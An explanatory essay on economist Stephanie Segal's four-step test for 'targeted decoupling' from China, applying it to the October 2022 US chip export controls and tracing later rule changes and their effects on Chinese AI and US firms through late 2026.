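# Stephanie Segal on US Semiconductor Export Controls on China

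## Stephanie Segal and the October 2022 chip rules

Stephanie Segal is an economist who has written on when the United States should restrict its economic ties with China. She began in mergers and acquisitions at J.P. Morgan, according to the Center for Global Development, then worked as an economist in several offices of the US Treasury, as an adviser to the US executive director at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and as a senior economist at the IMF. She co-directed the Treasury's East Asia office until 2017 and was later a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She is now a senior associate at E3G, a climate policy think tank. E3G's staff profile, *Stephanie Segal*, also lists a non-resident fellowship at the Center for Global Development and a seat on a public policy group run by the Bretton Woods Committee.

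Segal's main work on China is *Degrees of Separation* (Segal, Reynolds and Roberts 2021), a CSIS report published in October 2021. It proposed "targeted decoupling", or cutting specific economic activities with China while keeping the rest of the relationship, and set out a four-part test for choosing the activities. Artificial intelligence was one of its three case studies. A year later the US government made its largest cut of this kind through export controls, which forbid selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces these controls for goods with both civilian and military uses, restricted China's access to advanced computer chips and the machines that make them.

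Chip controls are usually handled by security specialists and engineers, but they work by stopping sales, so many of their costs and effects are economic. The seller loses revenue that might have paid for research. A foreign competitor may take the order, or the customer may start building its own substitute. Matthew Reynolds, one of Segal's co-authors, raised these points within weeks of the rules in CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, noting that China was the largest market by revenue for the three major US makers of chipmaking equipment. Segal and Reynolds had given a talk on decoupling in March 2022. NSI's summary of it, *Degrees of Separation* (2022), lists export controls among the steps open to the United States and its allies and calls for a more cohesive allied front.

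### Why advanced chips matter, and who makes them

A chip is a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that can hold billions of microscopic switches called transistors. Logic chips do the calculating. DRAM chips hold data while a computer is working on it, and NAND flash chips keep data when the power is off.

Training an AI model consists largely of repeatedly multiplying very large tables of numbers and adjusting the model a little each time. The multiplications can be split into small operations that run at the same time, so chips with many processing units suit the task. The largest models are too big for one chip, so developers spread them over hundreds or thousands. These chips must keep passing results to one another, and a fast chip with a slow connection spends much of its time waiting. Supercomputers also need parallel processing and fast connections between chips. Governments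 use them to model nuclear explosions and missile flight, as well as for many civilian purposes.

No country produces AI chips entirely on its own. Two US firms, Nvidia and AMD, dominated their design in 2022. In CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen, then head of the think tank's AI governance project, cites an estimate that Nvidia had 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China. Designers use specialised software from Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, all based in the United States, although Siemens of Germany owns Mentor. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a note in the American Journal of International Law, put the US share of world chip fabrication at 12 per cent, with none of the most advanced chips. Those came from Asian factories, mainly those of TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea.

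The factories depend on machines from a few firms in three countries: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML and ASM International in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. A single machine can cost more than $100 million. American leverage over China therefore lay in chip design, design software and machinery, and BIS focused its rules on those areas.

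### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) is the legal text of the October 2022 chip rules. BIS put it into force before taking public comments. The limits on chipmaking equipment took effect on 7 October, those on the activities of Americans on 12 October, and those on chips and supercomputers on 21 October.

For chips, BIS set a threshold with two conditions, and a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both.

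- Processing: the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the bit length of each operation, is 4,800 or more.
- Connection: the chip can exchange data with other chips, leaving aside volatile memory such as DRAM, at a total of 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to represent each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a limit on speed alone would give different results at different bit lengths. Multiplying speed by bit length makes the results comparable. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip has several scores, the highest counts. Exporters take the figures from the manufacturer's manual or brochure. They use the speed for "dense" tables of numbers and ignore the higher speeds that some chips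 reach by skipping zeros.

Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for AI training at the time, shows how the test works. NVIDIA's data sheet (2021) lists the chip's dense speed as 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits.

312 × 16 = 4,992

624 × 8 = 4,992

Both results are 4 per cent above 4,800. At 64 bits, the precision that much scientific computing needs, the A100 reaches only 19.5 trillion operations per second and scores 1,248, but only the highest score counts. Nvidia's NVLink system connects A100s at 600 gigabytes per second, which just meets the threshold of 600 or more. The A100 therefore met both conditions, and any sale to China would have needed a licence from BIS. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a small cut to either number was enough to avoid it, and Nvidia soon made a version with slower connections for Chinese customers.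 According to Allen, BIS included the connection test to cover data-centre chips without restricting powerful chips for single machines such as video game consoles.

A separate control on supercomputers depended on how the buyer would use the goods. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, so about 5,100 A100s at their peak 64-bit speed would reach the 64-bit threshold. An exporter who knows that an item will go into such a machine in China may need a licence even if the item normally requires none.

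The manufacturing limits aimed at China's ability to make advanced chips for itself. BIS required a licence for certain advanced chipmaking equipment going anywhere in China. It also required one for any item under US export law, however ordinary, if the exporter knew that it would help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant making any of the following, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out:

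| Type of chip | Production that brings a plant under the control |
|---|---|
| Logic | Non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres, or below |
| DRAM | 18 nanometres half-pitch or less |
| NAND flash | 128 layers or more |

The nanometre figures are labels for generations of manufacturing, and smaller means more advanced. Non-planar transistors rise above the silicon surface, which gives better control of the current at small sizes. The limit for logic chips was well behind the most advanced manufacturing, since Intel had begun mass production at 14 nanometres in 2014. But Allen notes that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had reached that stage only in 2022, so the limit cut into existing production. The rules also required a licence to supply parts to Chinese firms trying to build their own chipmaking machines.

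BIS also restricted the work of "US persons", a term that covers companies as well as individuals. They now needed a licence to support the development or production of chips at or beyond the limits in China. Support includes shipping an item, arranging its shipment or servicing it, even when the item lies outside US export law. For example, an American engineer could no longer service a foreign-built machine at an advanced Chinese plant without a licence. US law already restricted help with weapons of mass destruction, but generally only where the person knew of the link. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian industry to the armed forces, had made that link too hard to see. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* reported that the change left at least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip firms, all US citizens, in doubt about their jobs.

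Most advanced chips are made outside the United States, so a control on American exports alone would not have covered them. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. For example, a Chinese company might design an AI chip above the threshold and order it from a factory in Taiwan. If the factory relies on specified US software or technology, or on major equipment derived from it, the chips need a US licence before they can go to China. Allen judged that no advanced chip factory could do without American technology, which gave the rule nearly worldwide reach. BIS wrote one version of the rule for advanced chips, one for supercomputers, and one for 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. The 28 include the National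 University of Defense Technology and the surveillance firms SenseTime and Megvii.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could grant licences for these goods, but for most of them it adopted a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse applications by default. The main exception was for chip plants in China owned by companies with headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries. BIS would consider their applications case by case. TSMC and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix soon obtained one-year licences. BIS expected about 1,700 more applications a year, nearly all for advanced chips and computers containing them. It also allowed some foreign companies to keep testing and assembling restricted chips in China until April 2023 if the final customers were outside China.

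### The government's stated aims

BIS justified the rules on military and human rights grounds, saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, run autonomous weapons systems and monitor its own citizens. These uses alone don't explain why a Chinese retailer or a university hospital should also lose access. Allen's explanation is that narrower controls had failed. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from selling its best processors to China's military supercomputer centres, but the National University of Defense Technology kept building machines with them by buying through shell companies. Allen reasoned that if commercial buyers pass chips to the army, only an end to all sales can keep the army from getting them.

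Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason three weeks before the rules. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* quotes at length from his speech of 16 September 2022, in which he said that the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale", aiming to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said this was no longer enough, and that for technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead ..."

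Under a sliding scale, the limit rises as American technology improves, so China may buy technology that the United States has surpassed. The October 2022 rules set fixed limits instead, so that each new generation of US chips would widen the gap between what American and Chinese customers could buy. Reynolds saw the attempt to degrade China's existing chipmaking capacity as a further break with the past. Sullivan's aim of maximising the US lead is also harder to satisfy than the legal text's aim of keeping chips out of weapons programmes, which is met if the army cannot get them. Maximising a lead has no obvious stopping point, and it gives the government a reason to restrict purely civilian uses too.

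In the text of the rules, BIS describes the new chip controls as unilateral, meaning that other supplier countries have no matching controls, and promises to replace them if an international export control regime adopts its own. The Netherlands and Japan later introduced controls on chipmaking equipment.

### Later changes to the US rules

BIS has revised the controls many times. The entries below up to September 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), unless they cite another source.

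- October 2023: BIS changed the chip test to take in total processing performance and performance density, which relates performance to the chip's area. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) describes the purpose as curbing workarounds.
- December 2024: BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside AI processors, widened the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment and added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List.
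- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that sorted countries into three tiers. The Trump administration rescinded it later that year.
- August 2025: BIS approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that give the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. Earlier in the year it had required a licence for the H20.
- September 2025: BIS withdrew, with effect from the end of the year, the standing authorisations that let Samsung and SK Hynix supply their plants in China without individual licences. The same month brought a "50 percent affiliates rule", extending Entity List restrictions to companies that listed firms own by half or more, which CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes as since delayed.
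- May 2026: New guidance clarified when exports of advanced computing goods to Chinese-headquartered firms outside China need a licence, as Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, reports.
- November 2026: BIS turned to remote access, meaning the use of chips over a network from another country. Under a rule in force since 19 November, advanced chips need a licence if they are for data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered customers, and tightens the checks on factories that make chips for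 outside designers.

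## Segal's test for restricting trade with China, applied to chips

Segal's team began work on *Degrees of Separation* in the spring of 2020. In an interim report published in February 2021, Segal and Dylan Gerstel traced US-China relations back to President Nixon's visit in 1972 and concluded that cutting all economic ties was neither feasible nor in the American interest. The final report, published in October 2021, offers a method for deciding which ties to cut. Segal finished it a year before the chip rules, so it contains her reasoning and a comment on earlier chip controls but does not assess the rules themselves.

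### The four steps

Segal complained that Washington kept adding restrictions without agreed criteria for choosing them. Her team wrote that such decisions "may appear ad hoc at best" and at worst work against American goals. Her test applies to one activity at a time, not to a whole industry.

1. Name the risk. The assessor sets out what harm the activity could do, starting from official documents such as the National Security Strategy.
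2. Rank US objectives. The assessor scores the activity's effect on each relevant goal as positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous, and decides which goals matter most where they conflict. The goals cover geostrategy, economics, values, global rules, global public goods such as a stable climate, and technology. If the result is positive or neutral, the review ends and the activity continues.
3. Check that a restriction would work.
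4. Respect US law and international obligations.

Effectiveness is a major part of Segal's test because she does not treat harm alone as a sufficient reason for a ban. A restriction must also produce a better outcome than leaving the activity alone, which depends on whether the United States leads in the field and whether its allies will follow.

Controls generally protect a country's lead over its competitors. A country that is level with them or behind loses access to their ideas when it cuts ties, and has more trouble seeing what they are doing. Allies matter because their companies can take over the sales that American firms give up, which officials call backfill. Segal's team cites Jeremy Pelter, then acting head of BIS, who warned a congressional commission in September 2021 that unilateral controls could harm American innovation in this way. The team did not assume that allies would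 join the controls. About two-thirds of all countries, including Japan, South Korea and Australia, traded more with China than with the United States.

Segal's team called the legal step the most straightforward of the four and perhaps the most consequential. Predictable rules encourage investment and distinguish democracies from authoritarian states.

### The trial on AI research

The team tried the test on AI research collaboration between Americans and Chinese, and identified the seven objectives that collaboration affected most. Two scores were positive, because both economies would gain from higher productivity and researchers who work together have to agree on ethical standards. Two were negative. Each side learns what the other can do, which erodes any military or intelligence advantage, and joint work ties together technical systems that US policymakers had come to accept would separate.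 The team scored technological leadership, human rights and resistance to authoritarianism as ambiguous, because the effect on them would depend on how each country used the results.

The team judged that the Biden administration put values and technology first. This left the overall result ambiguous, so the team checked whether restrictions would be effective, and the evidence weighed against them. The United States still seemed to be ahead in AI, but in 2020 China passed it for the first time in citations of journal articles, with 20.7 per cent of the world total against 19.8 per cent. America's lead also relied on foreigners. About two-thirds of new AI PhDs in North America came from abroad, and more than 80 per cent of the international graduates in the United States stayed there. Allies were signing research agreements with Washington but also saw it as a competitor, and President Macron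 of France had publicly opposed joining together against China. Segal's team therefore preferred closer work with allies to restrictions, and said any restrictions should generally target particular end-users rather than technologies.

This case study lists chips as one of the four things an AI industry needs, along with talent, data and software. The team credited advances in chip design and processing with most of AI's progress over the previous decade. It said the US government had already restricted chips and related hardware more aggressively than any other part of AI, with controls on Huawei, the memory maker Fujian Jinhua and SMIC. It added that the controls had reduced Huawei's revenue but had also probably pushed China to develop key chip technology at home, at the expense of American firms. *Degrees of Separation* comes closest to a view on chip controls here, where it identifies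 a drawback but doesn't call the controls a mistake.

### Chip sales under the same test

Applying Segal's four-step test to the October 2022 rules, using the facts available that month, gives a different result. That result is not Segal's own verdict.

For chips, the risk is clearly military use. CSIS quoted BIS at the time as saying it was restricting chips "used in military applications". Segal's team had already described military-civil fusion as a particular problem.

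The second step is to score the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The table uses the seven objectives from the AI case study.

| US objective | AI research collaboration (Segal's team) | Chip and equipment sales (application of her test) |
|---|---|---|
| Technological leadership | Ambiguous | Ambiguous: sales fund US research but strengthen Chinese competitors |
| Military and intelligence advantage | Negative | Negative: the same chips can run weapons simulations |
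| Economic growth | Positive | Positive: buyer and seller both gain |
| Shared ethical standards | Positive | Neutral: a sale requires no agreement on ethics |
| Accepting separate technical systems | Negative | Negative: Chinese developers keep building on US hardware |
| Human rights | Ambiguous | Negative: China uses advanced computing to monitor its citizens |
| Resisting authoritarianism | Ambiguous | Negative: stronger Chinese technology firms strengthen the state |

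The last two scores follow the team's reasoning in its other case studies. The team scored sharing human genetic data as negative for human rights because China had used such data to identify members of minorities. It scored American investment in Chinese companies as negative for resisting authoritarianism because those companies' growth supports the Communist Party's legitimacy.

The score for technological leadership is the hardest to determine. Three weeks before the rules, ChinaFile's *New Export Controls on Chinese Semiconductors May Prove Self-Defeating* (2022) argued that broad limits on older equipment would damage American firms and might do little to stop Chinese firms from innovating. It recommended advancing the technological frontier instead. Even if the score for leadership were positive, four others would be negative, most of them on goals the administration ranked highly,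 so the review would still move on to effectiveness.

Chips do better on this point than research did. Anyone can copy a paper or a piece of code once a researcher posts it, but a chip has to leave a factory and cross a border, and a chipmaking machine also needs spare parts and regular servicing. Few companies make these goods, and the American position was much stronger in chip design and design software than in research. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, BIS picked 11 types of advanced chipmaking machine for which US technology had no foreign substitute. The US did not lead in the most advanced factories or lithography machines. Physical goods can also get past controls, as the Intel processors bought through shell companies had shown, and a box of chips is much easier to hide than a bus-sized machine.

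The position of allies was less favourable, since none had matching controls in October 2022. This mattered little at first for AI chips, because the foreign direct product rule covered any factory that relied on American technology. It mattered more for equipment. A Chinese plant could not immediately replace the 11 types of American machine, but Dutch and Japanese firms now had a reason to develop substitutes. Three months after the rules, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) argued that American control over tools and AI chip design was secure in the short term, but that foreign firms would have a strong incentive to replace American suppliers if their governments did not act.

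Segal had looked for willing partners. Rhodium Group's *Freeze in Place*, an early analysis of the rules, described something closer to compulsion, with Washington using the reach of its law and an implicit threat of wider measures to get other countries to cooperate. Such pressure can stop a sale, but it also means allies are expected to accept losses for a policy they did not choose. Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping Away at Global Semiconductor Supply Chains* urged Washington to take those losses into account.

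Segal's test, read strictly, would have required the United States to secure Dutch and Japanese support before acting. But there was a good argument against waiting. As CSIS explains, Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, and each month of negotiation would have given them more time. Washington also wanted to show allies that it would bear costs itself before asking them to.

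On these facts, the limits on AI chips pass the effectiveness check. The limits on equipment pass for a few years, but for longer only if the Netherlands and Japan join. That judgement was uncertain at the time. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, described the rules' aim as fatally undermining China's ability to make chips, but left open whether they would work.

The legal step raises more doubts about the rules' predictability than about the authority to issue them. BIS had long regulated exports of this kind. World Trade Organization rules limit export bans but contain an exception for essential security interests, and the United States has long held that each country judges those interests for itself. But Segal wanted a legal check partly so that companies could plan, and *The United States Announces Export Controls* calls the rules an "interim final rule", which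 took effect before the public could comment.

The rules also depart from the team's advice to restrict end-users rather than technologies, since they cover a Chinese hospital as well as a weapons laboratory. That advice came from a study of research, where the main input is people and a broad ban would drive away talent the United States needs. It applies less well to chips, because a hospital or a shell company can resell them to the army.

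### How much depends on the assessor

Segal's team described naming risks and ranking objectives as "highly subjective". It held discussions with experts for each case study and consistently found that "where you stand depends on where you sit". People from business and universities generally favoured closer ties with China, while those with a national security background were far more cautious.

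For chips, the ranking of goals matters more than any single score. An assessor who put economic growth first could judge chip sales positive overall and end the review without asking whether a ban would work. Segal takes the ranking from the statements and actions of the administration in office rather than choosing her own. Her test can therefore show whether a restriction serves the government's goals, but not whether the government has chosen the right goals.

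Choosing the objectives is also a judgement. The seven in the table suit research collaboration, but Segal's longer list includes two others that bear on chips: resilient supply chains, and stability around Taiwan, the home of TSMC. In NSI's summary of the March 2022 talk, Segal describes the rivalry as ultimately one between democracy and authoritarianism, which supports ranking values highly. According to the same summary, more economic engagement can reduce tensions. A chip ban might therefore score well on values and badly on stability, and the test has no fixed way to weigh one against the other.

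The test is good at exposing restrictions that would fail, but the team's three case studies give little guidance on how wide a restriction should be once it passes. That is a large gap for chips, because the government has to set a threshold and decide whether to raise it later. AI research and investment came out ambiguous overall, genetic data had a mix of positive, negative and ambiguous scores, and the team did not recommend a general ban in any of the three. It preferred incentives to formal restrictions for genetic data. For investment, it favoured action against specific companies, with a very high bar, because Chinese firms could raise money elsewhere.

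### Overall benefit or net benefit

Segal's team disagreed about whether to judge an activity by its overall benefit (whether the United States gains from it) or its net benefit (whether the United States gains more than China does), and where to set the threshold depends partly on the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chip sale is worth $10 million to the United States and $15 million to China. On overall benefit, the sale should go ahead because the United States gains $10 million. On net benefit, the United States should block the sale and give up that $10 million, because China would gain $5 million more than it would.

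Segal and her co-authors "struggled to agree" on whether to use overall or net benefit. American policy had traditionally assumed that Chinese growth was good for the United States, and paid little attention to who gained more. The Trump administration's tariffs, which imposed costs on both countries, broke with that assumption. Net benefit is difficult to measure because it depends on both the technology and what each country does with it. The team settled on overall benefit for economic goals, "within certain constraints" that it did not define. It also expected pressure to show a net benefit.

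Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, which Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* calls the "Sullivan Doctrine", implies the opposite choice. A lead grows when China slows down, even if the United States gains nothing. Steinfeld (2025) quotes Sullivan as saying that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries", which makes China's loss an aim of the policy. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it issued the rules, reasoned similarly. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he linked the rules to "technological overmatch", the principle that American forces should never enter a fair fight.

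The net-benefit standard makes sense for weapons, since an army's strength matters only in comparison with its opponent's. It is harder to defend for a chip used to recommend products to shoppers. Washington would allow that sale under the overall-benefit standard unless the chip was likely to reach the Chinese army. It might block the sale under the net-benefit standard because a richer Chinese technology industry narrows the American lead. American companies' lost sales are a direct argument against a control under the overall-benefit standard, but they are acceptable under the net-benefit standard as long as China loses more.

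American companies' lost sales still matter. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* explains that chip companies need large sales to recover their very high fixed costs, with American firms spending nearly $50 billion on capital in 2022 alone. Lower sales leave less money for research and make each chip more expensive to produce. A control that hurts China more than the United States this year could therefore shrink the American lead later. Reinsch (2022), in *Export Controls*, described the dilemma as a choice between giving an adversary things it should not have and "kneecapping" one's own industry. Neither standard counts losses to allies, such as those of ASML or Tokyo Electron, although these may decide whether the Netherlands and Japan cooperate.

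Segal's position is closer to Sullivan's than her choice of overall benefit suggests. That choice covers only economic goals, and her team acknowledges in its study of investment that technological leadership "implies relative winners and losers". Once a government ranks leadership above growth, her test has to count relative gains. She and Sullivan disagree about how to obtain the lead. Segal's team wrote that US leadership "hinges on smart offense", meaning investment in innovation, openness to foreign talent and work with allies, with defensive measures needed only in some instances. Chip controls can hold China back, but they don't improve American chips. Five years later, Wessner (2026) argued similarly in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment.

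Washington has not settled on either standard. The Congressional Research Service reports that some groups want to lift controls on advanced chips to help American companies compete and perhaps keep Chinese buyers dependent on them, while others fear that sales would fill gaps in China's own supply. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls. Selling chips for revenue fits the overall benefit standard, while strict enforcement fits the net benefit standard. Rhodium treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as central to the debate. If a small advantage in computing power can compound in this way, relative position matters more than it did when Segal's team chose its standard in 2021.

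## Effects on Chinese AI and on US firms

Whichever standard Washington adopts, it needs to know how much the controls have hurt China and American companies. Segal's effectiveness check also requires comparing the controls with leaving trade alone. Nobody can observe what China would have built if it had kept buying Nvidia's best chips after 2022, so the evidence is indirect. China is well behind in computing power, but much less so in AI models.

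### Redesigned and smuggled chips

Nvidia released the A800, a modified A100, within weeks of the October 2022 rules. It kept the A100's processing score but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second, below the rules' threshold of 600. The H800 was a similar version of the newer H100. Chinese companies could buy both without a licence until October 2023, when BIS dropped the connection-speed condition and began requiring a licence for any chip with a high enough processing score.

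That year of open sales complicates the best-known argument against the controls, which is that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek succeeded despite them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites DeepSeek as a laboratory that worked around hardware limits, crediting better memory management and synthetic data rather than the most advanced chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers did find ways to cope with the chips' slow connections, but the H800 kept most of the H100's processing power, so V3 is weak evidence of what DeepSeek could have done if the first rules had worked as BIS intended.

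Smugglers have also supplied chips. Chatham House, a London think tank, says this trade is reportedly widespread and growing, with Malaysia and Singapore among the alleged transit points. The true size of the trade is unknown. Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their AI chips stay in authorised places.

### China's own chips

Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, argues that the controls work, but not well enough. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) begins with chipmaking equipment, which accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost of an advanced plant. Five American, Dutch and Japanese firms hold 80 to 85 per cent of the market for this equipment. McGuire estimates that a plant using only Chinese machines could probably make nothing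 more advanced than 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. He quotes ASML's chief executive as saying that China is 10 to 15 years away from matching the company's most advanced machines.

McGuire also says that China cannot make chips at 5 nanometres or below without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019, at American request, so the largest obstacle to Chinese chipmaking predates the October 2022 rules.

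China has still advanced past the 14-nanometre limit. In 2023 Huawei, which designs the country's main alternative to Nvidia's AI chips, released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* called this a breakthrough, but noted that a factory can make such chips with equipment the controls did not cover. Older lithography machines can print finer patterns if the factory exposes the same layer several times. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error, which lowers the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. According to McGuire, Dutch and Japanese machines and maintenance have helped SMIC improve its yields and expand.

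Low yields and scarce machines limit how many AI chips China can produce. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the country could make at most 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2025, as Zafar reported in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. McGuire estimated that the best American AI chip performs five times as well as the best Chinese one. By those figures, Huawei's maximum output for the year would equal about 40,000 of the best American chips. Kessler had an incentive to give a low number because he was defending his agency's controls.

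Some of Huawei's chips may not be Chinese products. In a letter released by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025, *Moolenaar*), its chairman, John Moolenaar, said that Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea, according to the available evidence. If he is right, part of Huawei's apparent progress reflects poor enforcement rather than Chinese self-sufficiency.

The gap between the two countries' best chips seems to be growing. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The forecast relies on company roadmaps, which companies often miss. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, but that uses more of a scarce supply.

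Wessner is more impressed by China's progress. He told Congress that Chinese firms had gone a long way towards overcoming the controls on equipment and materials and could now make chips close to the leading edge. Much of his disagreement with McGuire arises because Wessner describes what Chinese plants can make with all their machines, many of them foreign, while McGuire's 90-nanometre estimate is for a plant with no foreign machines.

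### Chinese models

Several of China's leading AI scientists say a shortage of computing power is their main handicap. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published congressional testimony (FDD 2026) that quotes three of them speaking at a meeting at Tsinghua University on 10 January 2026. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave Chinese companies at most a 20 per cent chance of producing the world's leading AI firm within five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap with the United States might be widening, and Yao Shunyu of Tencent blamed limited production capacity. Their employers all want more chips, but the scientists were speaking to colleagues in China rather than lobbying Washington.

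Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues, however, that the gap between US and Chinese AI narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and that models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are now at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) made up under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The 2026 figure overstates their quality, because developers also choose models for price and openness. But it is good evidence of adoption, which Chatham House thinks matters as much as having the best model.

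A country that is far behind in chips can still be close behind in models, because a single good model needs only part of a country's computing power. More chips let a company run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. Efficient algorithms let a laboratory do more with fewer chips, and Chatham House argues that this has made hardware a poor target for controls. But American laboratories can use the same algorithms on larger clusters. The controls have therefore probably slowed Chinese AI without stopping Chinese companies from following the leaders closely.

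This evidence does not show whether the controls have met the military aim in BIS's legal text. Model rankings do not show which processors the Chinese army has. Smugglers could plausibly supply the roughly 5,100 A100s needed to reach BIS's supercomputer threshold. Controls that let some smuggled chips through could therefore fail to keep them out of weapons laboratories while still depriving commercial AI companies of the much larger numbers they want.

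### What Nvidia may sell to China

In late 2026 Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence, but not the newer and more powerful Blackwell chips. President Trump agreed to H200 sales in 2025, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications one by one. BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* gives the main conditions:

- An outside laboratory must check each shipment's technical capabilities before export.
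- China may receive no more than half as many chips as American customers buy.
- Nvidia must certify that the United States has enough H200s.
- Chinese buyers must show adequate security procedures and may not use the chips for military purposes.

The United States also collects a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they arrive from TSMC's factories in Taiwan on their way to China.

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed requests to sell China 3.4 million AI chips from Nvidia and AMD, of which BIS had approved more than 879,000. The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, and the committee said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for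 China* (2026) adds that the entries run from December 2025 to May 2026 and are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Even so, BIS approved more than four times as many chips in six months as Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year. Licensing decisions in Washington could change China's chip supply faster than SMIC is likely to.

Few of these chips have reached mainland China, because Beijing has restricted them too. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each by November, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. On 17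 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's November 2026 rule sets the threshold for remote access at a combined processing score of 12 million for a data centre or a group of linked ones. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Data centres that already exceed it for Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

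### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defended H200 sales by arguing that they discourage Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch up. Pottinger (2026), who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called that idea a "fantasy". Beijing's conduct since then supports Pottinger. It held back American chips that its companies wanted, to reduce their dependence on US technology.

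Allen had reached a similar view about equipment in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which uses company accounts and trade data up to 2024. China published targets for replacing foreign chipmaking machines in 2015, three years before the first major American chip controls. It also came to dominate solar panels without facing comparable controls. Research spending by China's eight largest listed chip toolmakers grew very fast before and after the October 2022 rules, though somewhat more slowly in the last two years of his data.

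But Allen does not deny that controls increased China's determination. After the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology from its supply chain, although it faced no significant controls itself. Later controls gave Chinese toolmakers more willing customers but denied them American parts and expertise. By Allen's count, they still supplied only 9.6 per cent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein estimated about 15 per cent.

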